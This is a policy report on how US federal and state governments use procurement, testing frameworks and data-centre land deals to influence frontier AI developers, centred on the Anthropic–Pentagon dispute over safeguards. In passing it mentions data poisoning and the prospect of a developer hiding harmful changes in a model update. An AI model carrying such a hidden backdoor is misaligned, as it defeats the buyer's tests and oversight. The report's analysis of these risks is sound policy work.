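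The third pathway needs no new rule. An agency can give points for participating in the framework when it scores bids, or consider participation when it judges whether a company is fit to do the work. A large contractor can also require its AI supplier to participate. Officials have reason to reward participation because they generally cannot assess a frontier model themselves and don't want to have chosen one that later causes a serious cyber incident.

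Tillipman expects the framework to develop as FedRAMP and CMMC did. These precedents are plausible, but both are cases where guidance became compulsory, which does not always happen. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to handling the risks of AI published in 2023, is still voluntary despite calls in Congress to require it. Turning guidance into a requirement can also be slow. CMMC has its origins in 2010, and the Pentagon was still revising its rules when Schoemaker wrote in 2024. At that speed, a requirement for AI developers would arrive long after the models that prompted it.

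The informal pathway could work much faster, but the evidence for it still consists mostly of predictions. TechTarget, a technology news publisher, also expects that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. Neither TechTarget nor Tillipman cites a call for bids that gives credit for participation. Such calls are usually public, so researchers could search them for references to the framework.

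### Secret standards

If participation becomes a condition of sale, companies' access to a large market will depend partly on a threshold few people can see. Tillipman objects to this. The NSA director can designate a model whether or not its developer has asked for a decision, and officials share their assessments only when they think it appropriate. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. A company that loses a contract can challenge how its bid was scored, but it may never learn why the director designated its model.

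The designation is a warning about a model's capabilities, not an endorsement. It could still help sell the model, because a developer can tell agencies that the government has examined it. A secret process would give that advantage to the companies that officials invite to take part. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the framework's preview. Secrecy could therefore make the government more dependent on a few large suppliers.

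The government has good reasons to keep some of the process secret. Published test questions soon become useless because developers can train their models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. Details of how a model attacked a system could help real attackers, and the benchmarks may draw on intelligence about what foreign hackers can do. Tillipman accepts that the tests should be confidential but objects to also hiding the standard and the reasons for a decision.

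Export controls offer a possible compromise. For decades the US government has published the technical limits above which a product needs a licence, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes the same approach for AI, with a public threshold based on computing power or capability and tests that are kept secret.

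The comparison has limits, because a developer has to test its model to find out how well it can hack, whereas anyone can see how long an encryption key is. A threshold based on computing power is easier to check but would miss small, specialised models. Even so, a public description of which kinds of attack count, with examples, would give companies a much better idea of whether their models are covered.

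An official partnership has already published results without revealing the test. In October 2026 Scale AI released the first benchmark from its work with CAISI, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. Scale described the method and the results for about 30 models but withheld the data so that developers could not train on them (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). The results are also useful to buyers because they show that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

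Tillipman would have CAISI set public standards, outside laboratories do much of the testing, and the NSA supply classified threat details in a separate annex. This would also reduce the danger that a single agency with early access to every frontier model becomes a target for spies and industry lobbyists. But more laboratories would have access to unreleased models, and each would need strong security.

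### After the August deadline

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to deliver the benchmarks and the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would meet the next day to discuss it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The official gave no details of its contents. The White House also declined to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

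The government still had not published the framework in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists some basic points this left unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. A restriction on sharing would matter to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models before release.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process productive. But neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even disclose that a review took place (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). An agency that bought Astra could not tell from Altman's statement whether the model was safe.

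The government has pressured developers in other ways. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites these events as evidence that the framework is voluntary in name only. The events show that developers had reason to cooperate, but they do not confirm Tillipman's prediction about procurement, because the pressure came through export law and a direct request.

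CAISI has become less visible. About a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. A November Associated Press story, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reports that the office has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

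Some people quoted in the story fear political interference, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the office more money and influence. The office's independence will matter more if agencies start to rely on its results when they buy AI. A company could then lose a contract because of an unfavourable assessment, and officials might be tempted to protect a favoured supplier.

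A separate agreement could give agencies commitments that are easier to check. In September 2026 six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls on their models, a team to oversee those controls, outside assessments and a board committee to review the findings. The text leaves open the possibility that these steps will later become law or regulation (Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

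A contracting officer could easily ask whether a bidder has such an auditor. But the officer would learn little about risk from the answer unless the contract also specified what the auditor must examine and required the company to fix any serious problems.

### California's certification order

States can set their own purchase terms. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on 30 March 2026, giving California's agencies 120 days to introduce certification requirements for companies that want to sell AI to the state. The date for the new standards was 28 July. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* (2026), an opinion article by the legal consultant Cat Casey, describes three areas that the certifications must cover:

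- Illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent.
- Harmful bias, including whether the company has a system for managing it.
- Violations of civil rights, such as unlawful discrimination, surveillance and interference with free speech or voting.

Only the first of the order's three areas deals directly with misuse of AI by the public, and it covers only one kind. None of the three covers help with weapons or cyberattacks, loss of control, or the security of model weights. California could add these areas later without building a new system, since companies will already be submitting certificates and the state will have staff to review them.

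Companies can make their case to the agencies that write certification requirements before those requirements take effect. Defence contractors managed to narrow the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) and delay it for years, so Casey's argument that companies cannot lobby at this stage seems too strong.

State and federal terms may also conflict. The order directs California's chief information security officer to review federal decisions that name a company as a supply chain risk, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic, and to disregard those the officer considers improper. Casey warns that a company could eventually face 50 sets of state requirements on top of federal ones. Large developers can afford the extra compliance work more easily than small ones, so differing rules could leave governments with fewer suppliers.

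### What state contracts contain

Most state contracts for AI are still ordinary technology contracts. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 contracts from California, Florida and Utah.

| Type of provision | Share of all provisions | Average number per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate, such as indemnities | 77% | 13.5 |
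| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting | 5.3% | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity, such as encryption and breach notices | 3.0% | 0.5 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% | 0.4 |

The averages in the last column are calculated from the study's totals. They suggest that many contracts have no cybersecurity provision and that even more have none on fairness. The study's categories do not include dangerous capabilities or loss of control, so it cannot show how often states ask about them.

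Counting provisions is a crude measure of protection. One strong right to audit a supplier may protect more than ten vague promises, and an indemnity clause classed as boilerplate can give a company a good reason to avoid accidents. The three states may also differ from the rest. The percentages come from these 215 contracts, although Kim and Kesari refer to thousands in their introduction.

Weak terms last a long time. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, collected a separate set of more than 600 state AI contracts, which had an average length of seven years. A state that signed a seven-year contract in 2019 would have agreed its terms three years before ChatGPT appeared. The supplier may since have added a much more capable model to the product without the state having any right to new tests.

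In Michigan, even fairly simple technology did a lot of damage. In 2013 the state bought a system to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The contract had no meaningful provisions for independent audits or algorithmic transparency. Over the next two years the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people, and 93% of its fraud findings were false. According to Kim and Kesari, the state's $78 million replacement contract with Deloitte also lacks those provisions.

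Kim and Kesari recommend shorter contracts that a state renews only if the system passes new tests. They also want suppliers to complete a fact sheet on each system's training data, performance and known limitations, and to update it whenever they retrain the model. San José already asks for similar information about high-risk systems, and approves low-risk ones without a full review. For frontier models, a state could also ask about dangerous capabilities and weight security, and accept test results from a body such as CAISI if the state could see them.

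More than four-fifths of the contracts in the larger set came through a cooperative purchasing programme, in which one state negotiates terms that others can adopt without running their own competition. This spreads weak contracts across the country, but it would spread a good safety clause in the same way. Utah negotiated many of these agreements, so changing its standard terms would be an efficient first step that could affect AI suppliers in dozens of states.

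## When the government buyer asks for fewer safeguards

Purchase terms can also push developers to remove safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the government barred it from defence work and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

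US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon also awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

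In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

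On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the demand general policy in an AI strategy memo that required "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened otherwise to declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

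The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, a label the government had never before given an American company. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

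OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the agreement as allowing any lawful use and relying on existing laws and Pentagon policies to limit surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal, and on 2 March he published amendments that ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

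### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts.

The California case concerned a law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that the law was aimed at covert sabotage, not at open disagreement over a contract. The evidence included an email from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable security threat. The day after the designation, he wrote to the company that they were "very close" to a deal.

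The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account of the ruling, explains that this act also covers suppliers that may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that this did not require malicious intent, and that it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could supply updates. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed, not because of what Anthropic said in public. Judge Lin had concluded the opposite about the same events.

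On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

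| Government measure | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Judge Lin ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic | Unlawful; the government concedes that it had no legal basis |
| Designation under the sabotage law | Judge Lin set it aside |
| Designation under the Supply Chain Security Act | In force, with no reported decision on a rehearing |

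The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts, while civilian agencies may use it. A defence contractor may have to report any use of Claude in its Pentagon work and stop if the department tells it to. The contractor can still use Claude for unrelated business, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that it is unclear whether this includes administrative tasks that support both kinds of work.

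### Who decides what a limit means

Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to prevent domestic surveillance, but their terms differed on who would decide what counts as a violation. Anthropic wanted the contract to prohibit the surveillance itself. OpenAI's amendment applies "consistent with applicable laws", and the government is the first to interpret those laws.

Suppose government lawyers decide that the Pentagon may buy millions of Americans' location records and search them with AI. A contract that prohibits mass surveillance could still forbid this, but one that follows the government's reading of the law might not.

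The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's amendment leaves another gap. An analyst might ask a model to summarise a foreign suspect's messages and receive details about dozens of Americans who wrote to that person. Tillipman points out that the two sides could disagree over whether this counts as intentional surveillance, since the analyst did not set out to monitor Americans.

| Type of limit | Who interprets it | What the supplier can do about a violation |
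|---|---|---|
| The contract names a prohibited use | Both sides, then a court or other agreed process | Object or end the contract, usually afterwards |
| The contract refers to existing law | The government at first | Dispute the government's reading afterwards |
| The supplier runs a technical safeguard | The supplier | Block the request immediately |

Tillipman describes Anthropic as wanting the power to enforce its limits, but the company had little practical ability to do so. The California district court found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use.

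Even then, the supplier would have had poor options. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money later. Many military AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal purchasing rules, so the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. It may be able to end the contract, but by then the prohibited use has happened.

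### When a safeguard blocks a lawful use

OpenAI says its main protection is technical. It provides its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, controls access to them and uses classifiers, programs that detect prohibited requests or answers. It calls this combination its "safety stack".

If a classifier blocks a use the Pentagon considers lawful, the user does not get an answer. The Pentagon can then argue that the contract allows any lawful use, while OpenAI can argue that it also lets the company run its safety stack. Tillipman considers this conflict unresolved. OpenAI has published only parts of the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which term would prevail.

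The Pentagon's preference is clearer. Hegseth's memo tells officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military applications, and Tillipman reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

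The two sides can often settle such a conflict, as they did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to make the model suitable for the CDC's work. This is sensible, because a public health agency may have good reasons to ask questions that a developer would not answer for an anonymous customer.

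According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court later cited Claude's refusals in support of the security designation, even though Anthropic had resolved the problems. This gives other developers a reason to remove safeguards before the government complains. Some of those safeguards would also have stopped a dishonest employee or an intruder with a stolen password. A more permissive model is more dangerous if someone steals its weights.

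### The proposed clause for civilian agencies

On 6 March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, proposed similar terms for civilian purchases. Its draft clause would cover AI that a company sells to the government and AI that a contractor uses while doing government work. The law firm Baker Botts analysed the draft:

- **Refusals.** The government could use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system could not refuse a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and the clause would override the supplier's own terms of service.
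- **Ownership.** The government would own the data it put in, the system's outputs and any custom changes. Suppliers could not train models on government data.
- **American-made systems.** Contractors could use only AI "developed and produced in the United States", without components that foreign companies made, developed or controlled.
- **Reporting.** Contractors would have to disclose the AI systems they use within 30 days of winning a contract and report incidents within 72 hours.

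Under the draft rule on refusals, the government's contract would override a supplier's safeguards where the two conflict. Baker Botts thinks the rule would apply to filters and operating instructions but would not require a developer to retrain its model. A model could therefore still refuse some requests because of its training. The draft does not say how to distinguish refusals that reflect a supplier's policy from those that reflect a limit on what the model can do reliably. The same clause requires truthful answers, which could conflict with removing refusals that exist because a model tends to give wrong answers on a subject.

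The American-made rule would be hard to apply because the draft does not define how much of the work on a system must take place in the United States. A typical system might combine a model from a US company with training data labelled in Kenya, software from laboratories around the world and chips from Taiwan. A strict reading of the rule could exclude almost every supplier, while a loose one would do little to reduce dependence on other countries.

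Baker Botts also objects that the ownership terms go well beyond normal government rights. The government would even own improvements that came from its feedback, whoever paid for them. Developers that earn little from federal sales might leave the market. The firm also sees a conflict with the EU's AI Act, because the clause might forbid safeguards that the Act requires for high-risk systems.

The clause would be especially hard on smaller contractors. A company with 200 employees that sells document software to the Department of Veterans Affairs may use a large developer's model on standard terms it cannot negotiate. It would have to promise that the developer complies with the clause, with no way to check. If the promise was false, the company could be liable under the False Claims Act.

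Some parts of the draft could reduce AI risk. Incident reports and details of how developers trained their models would give the government more information, and limits on keeping government data would leave less for thieves to steal. GSA could keep these terms and drop the rule on refusals. It allowed 14 days for comments, although Baker Botts argues that the law requires 60 for a policy with such wide effects. The firm was objecting to the March draft, and any final version may differ.

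### The June memorandum on ending contracts

Trump's June 2026 national security memorandum gives the government another way to pressure suppliers, because it directs defence and intelligence agencies to drop contractors and subcontractors that show a pattern of acting against its AI policies. Agencies can do this without showing that a supplier might sabotage their systems. The power is narrower than Trump's February order because it covers only defence and intelligence work and applies within existing law. But companies can't be sure what counts as a "pattern". If a developer refused two proposed uses because its tests found serious errors, officials could treat the refusals as either responsible behaviour or repeated defiance.

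Even if agencies rarely use the memorandum, it gives cloud companies that resell several developers' models a reason to avoid the developer most likely to argue with the Pentagon. The memorandum came in the same month as the order on voluntary testing of frontier models, so the government was asking developers to cooperate on safety while introducing a new penalty for resisting military terms.

### The government's case

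The government argues that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses technology within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. After the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in MeriTalk).

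There is a strong democratic argument against letting a supplier restrict how the government uses its product. Congress can change surveillance law and voters can remove a president, but neither has similar control over a company's terms of service. A future supplier might use its terms to block a mission that most voters support. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that companies may criticise the government or decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its product.

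The Pentagon also denies wanting either of the uses that Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). On this account, the dispute was only about who makes the rule.

Michael later described Anthropic's limits as much wider. In November he complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court's account of what Anthropic offered is more reliable because it draws on emails between the two sides and facts the government did not dispute. By the end of the talks, Anthropic was insisting on only two restrictions.

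The government's other main argument is that a supplier must not be able to switch off a system during an operation. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that the Pentagon could call the company if it needed an exception. An officer under attack cannot wait for a company's managers to discuss the request.

But Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model running on Pentagon systems. The government stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off and argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version. The government's lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told the court that Anthropic might "manipulate the software" so that it did not work as the Pentagon expected (Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*).

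Hidden changes are a real concern, as the data-poisoning project on Isambard-AI showed, and a buyer's tests might miss them. But every developer poses the same risk, and the government conceded that Claude's technology was no more dangerous than that of similar models. The fear of a sudden shutdown applies more to OpenAI's arrangement, because OpenAI controls access to its models in the cloud.

A contract could address most of this concern by requiring the supplier to keep the system running for six months after either side ends the agreement, and to help with the move to a replacement. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. These requirements would protect operations without removing safeguards, but they would not satisfy officials who object to any private limit on lawful use.

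### The critics' case

Critics worry that a buyer who treats safeguards as defects will reward the least cautious seller. Suppose two developers offer equally capable models for selecting military targets. One tests its model and finds that it sometimes confuses ambulances with troop carriers, so the developer refuses to let the model act without human approval. The other runs no tests and accepts all of the buyer's terms. If the buyer chooses the second developer, both learn that testing can lose them a contract.

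The threatened penalty was also far larger than the contract. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic said the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would have been ten times the agreement's maximum value. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the label could now apply to a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

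The evidence that developers have become less cautious is mixed. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" but kept its safety stack, and public pressure led it to add a limit on surveillance. Anthropic gained customers. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store during the boycott of OpenAI, and the company went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But Judge Lin's orders had protected much of its business by then. A small developer that depended on federal contracts would find it much harder to refuse.

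A less visible danger is that developers will stop telling the government about their models' weaknesses. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a technical warning about Claude's reliability. Michael's memo then cited Anthropic's public statements as a reason to distrust the company. In a court brief, 38 employees of major AI companies said that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. The Pentagon needs that debate because developers often know more than their customers about when a model fails.

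Tillipman thinks that Congress and the courts, not contract negotiators, should settle questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons. A law would address the government's objection on democratic grounds and bind every supplier, so a cautious developer would not lose work to a less cautious one. It would also last longer than a company's promise, which new managers could drop. But Congress may take years to act, and agencies are already signing AI contracts.

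### Dependence on a few suppliers

The government found it hard to stop using a supplier it had called a threat. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran war through Maven Smart System, a military platform built by the data company Palantir. Adevărul, citing Al Jazeera, reports that the military also used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The military has confirmed using advanced AI tools in Iran and says humans make the final decisions, but these reports do not show how much the military's operations depended on Claude. In November Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

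The time and work needed to switch models depend on how deeply an agency has built the current one into its work. The Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week, and one contractor moved to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Staff who use a chatbot to draft letters can learn another one quickly. Replacing the model in a targeting system takes much longer, because engineers must reconnect the data, rewrite the instructions and test the whole system again. A new supplier may also need a security clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months.

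Discounted government-wide deals can make this problem worse. In August 2025 Anthropic and GSA announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government. Such deals give agencies quick access at a low price, but the discount may not last. If a supplier charges $1 million for the first year of a service normally worth $10 million, and agencies build tools that would cost $15 million to move, the supplier could charge almost $25 million in the second year before switching to a competitor at the normal price became cheaper that year. The same switching costs could lead an agency to keep a model that had failed a safety test. An agency could limit this dependence by fixing the renewal price in advance and paying a second supplier to keep a tested alternative ready.

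Buying models from two developers provides little backup if both models run on the same cloud. If each model is unavailable 0.1% of the time and the failures are independent, both will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. If all the downtime comes from a shared cloud service, both will be down together for almost nine hours a year. An attacker who broke into that service might also reach both models. Agencies that need a backup therefore have to ask where each model runs as well as who made it.

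The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic surprisingly little power over it. Military commanders relied on the model, but according to the Washington Post report, the administration was ready to use government powers to keep it until a replacement was available. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. Anthropic itself depended on companies that sold to the government, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation.

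Companies between the developer and the government, such as Palantir or a cloud provider, are in a stronger position than the developer because they can replace one model with another and keep the government as a customer. The remaining developers also gain each time the government excludes a competitor. If the government excluded another leading developer, or applied a strict American-made rule, it would have fewer alternatives and less power to insist on any terms, including safety tests.

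## Federal land and faster permits in exchange for security and testing

Governments can offer AI companies land and permits as well as contracts. Companies building the largest data centres are short of electricity and sites where they can build quickly, while US federal agencies own large sites near power lines and issue many of the permits a project needs. The government can therefore offer a company a site, a power connection or a faster permit decision if the company agrees to guard its models against theft and let the government test them. President Biden ordered a version of this exchange in January 2025, but six months later President Trump replaced his order with one that offers the land without those conditions.

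### The market failure in AI security

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, set out the economic case for the bargain in early 2025. Leading developers are racing one another, so a company that spends enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers may fall behind a rival that spends the money on a larger model. If neither spends enough and someone steals a model, the thief can run it for far less than it cost to train, and much of the harm falls on the public.

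In an invented example, a security programme costs $500 million and lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion. The programme prevents expected losses of $1.2 billion, but only $200 million of those losses would fall on the company. The company will not pay for the programme unless the government offers something worth at least $300 million in return.

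IFP thinks quick access to electricity is the most valuable thing the government can offer. It estimates that a data centre cost about $45,000 per Nvidia H100 chip to build, or $11,250 a year spread over four years, while electricity cost about $550 per chip a year. Companies therefore care much more about how soon they get power than about its price. On those figures, a month without power costs the owner of a 100,000-chip cluster about $94 million, so getting power a little over three months sooner would pay for the security programme in the example. The loss is smaller if the company can delay buying the chips, although it may still fall behind its rivals.

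Money alone would not solve the problem, because private companies also lack the expertise to stop the most capable attackers. IFP's 2025 advice on the government's AI Action Plan refers to Security Level 4, the level on the research organisation RAND's scale at which a data centre can withstand routine attacks by top-tier hackers. No AI training data centre had reached that level, though IFP thought one probably could within a few years.

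### Special Compute Zones

IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, almost 17 times the power demand of xAI's Colossus in March 2025. Suitable places include federal land, where local authorities have limited control, and retiring coal plants, which already have power lines. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants. It could also use the Defense Production Act to put data centre orders for gas turbines and transformers ahead of other customers'. The largest turbine maker was reportedly sold out beyond 2030, so this priority could be worth more than the land.

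In return, the companies that build, operate or use the data centres would have to meet security standards, including the highest level of the Pentagon's CMMC scheme, the high-impact FedRAMP baseline, and standards for access control, secure software and the hardware that protects sensitive data. Because the requirements cover users, an AI developer that only rents space would also have to comply.

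IFP accepts that these standards would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, so the NSA and other agencies would also help directly. They could review designs, attack the data centres to find weaknesses, screen staff, and check equipment for tampering before installation. Federal infrastructure programmes have attached similar security conditions before. Companies that received CHIPS Act money had to show how they would protect sensitive research, and a 2009 grant programme for electricity grids required cybersecurity plans.

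The cost to developers is hard to estimate because no company has built such a data centre. Operators design AI clusters for performance, and strict controls could slow down the machines and the staff. Confidential computing, which protects data while chips process it, was available for a single rack of servers but not yet robust enough for a whole cluster. IFP wants the Defense Department to build a pilot cluster at Security Level 4, which would also help companies and officials estimate the cost realistically.

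Faster permits would also give people living nearby less say over a very large industrial project. IFP suggests that the Defense Production Act might let agencies waive environmental reviews or override state zoning rules, and that agencies could keep classified parts of a review secret, which would make it harder for opponents to sue.

The zones could also raise AI risk by adding compute, since IFP hopes they will eventually total tens or even hundreds of gigawatts. If the power is ready before the security, AI companies will race faster while their models are still easy to steal. The government could reduce this risk by requiring each company to pass its security inspection before it starts training.

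### What Executive Order 14141 required

President Biden's *Executive Order 14141* (14 January 2025) told the Defense and Energy departments to each identify, if possible, at least three sites that companies could lease for data centres able to train frontier models. The departments had until the end of June to choose the companies, and the target for full operation was the end of 2027. Companies would own their data centres but pay market rent and all other costs.

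Applicants had to describe the training they planned to do and the security measures they proposed. The leases would then impose these duties:

| Subject | What the company had to do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Follow official standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security | Officials would choose from standards that already existed |
| Testing | Sign an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute on research and evaluations | No test result would block a model's release |
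| National security | Cooperate in regular assessments of models developed on the site | Only "as appropriate" |
| Investors | Report who financed the project and limit the role of anyone the departments objected to | Officials would decide whom to restrict |
| Small firms | Plan to offer spare computing capacity to start-ups on fair terms | Excluded capacity reserved for frontier training |

The testing agreement covered models that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, so a developer could not avoid it by training a model elsewhere and moving it in. The order's security standards covered weights developed at the site, but the order did not specify whether a copy of those weights in another data centre had to meet them.

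The duties also left a gap for tenants, because they bound only companies that had a contract with one of the departments. The order allowed one company to own a data centre while others operated it or worked there, so an AI developer that only rented machines might have had no such contract. The data centre's owner could promise to cooperate with evaluations but could not hand over the developer's model. The departments could have closed this gap with a flow-down clause, requiring contractors to impose the same duties on their tenants.

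The order also tried to limit dependence on a few large firms. The departments had to consult the Attorney General about how their choices would affect competition, and the order encouraged the chair of the Federal Trade Commission to take part. The departments also had to choose at least one group of small or medium-sized organisations if a qualified group applied, and to consider whether an applicant already had a federal site.

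Officials had a lot of discretion over the lease terms and the choice of winners. They had to include the terms only to the extent consistent with their legal powers and with national defence, national security or the public interest, "as appropriate". An official could have dropped a company's testing agreement by deciding that the agreement would delay an important project. Security was only one of 16 criteria for choosing the winners, and the order gave it no particular weight, so a company with excellent financing and mediocre security could have won.

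Some discretion was sensible because security standards need to change with the technology. But the order could have required model testing and let officials decide only how to do it.

The order set firmer requirements for computing hardware on military sites. It gave the Defense Department a year to issue regulations based on FedRAMP's high-impact standards, with penalties for violations and a review at least once a year. President Trump revoked the order before that deadline.

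IFP thought the order's security requirements were too weak. It also thought the order offered companies too little, because the order had no full plan for speeding up permits and required new clean electricity to match each data centre's use hour by hour. Each added duty makes a site worth less to a company, so a costly clean power requirement leaves less to spend on security.

### What the July 2025 order changed

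President Trump's order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* revoked Executive Order 14141 on 23 July 2025. It kept the offer of federal land and made faster permits available to many more projects.

| Subject | January 2025 order | July 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that qualify | Frontier AI data centres on chosen federal sites | AI data centres adding over 100 megawatts of demand, large suppliers of their equipment and power, and others that officials designate |
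| Environmental review | Companies pay for the reviews | New exemptions, and a presumption against review when federal aid is under half the cost |
| Financial support | Companies pay all costs, including market rent | Possible loans, guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| Electricity | New clean power | No clean power requirement; gas, coal and nuclear equipment can qualify |
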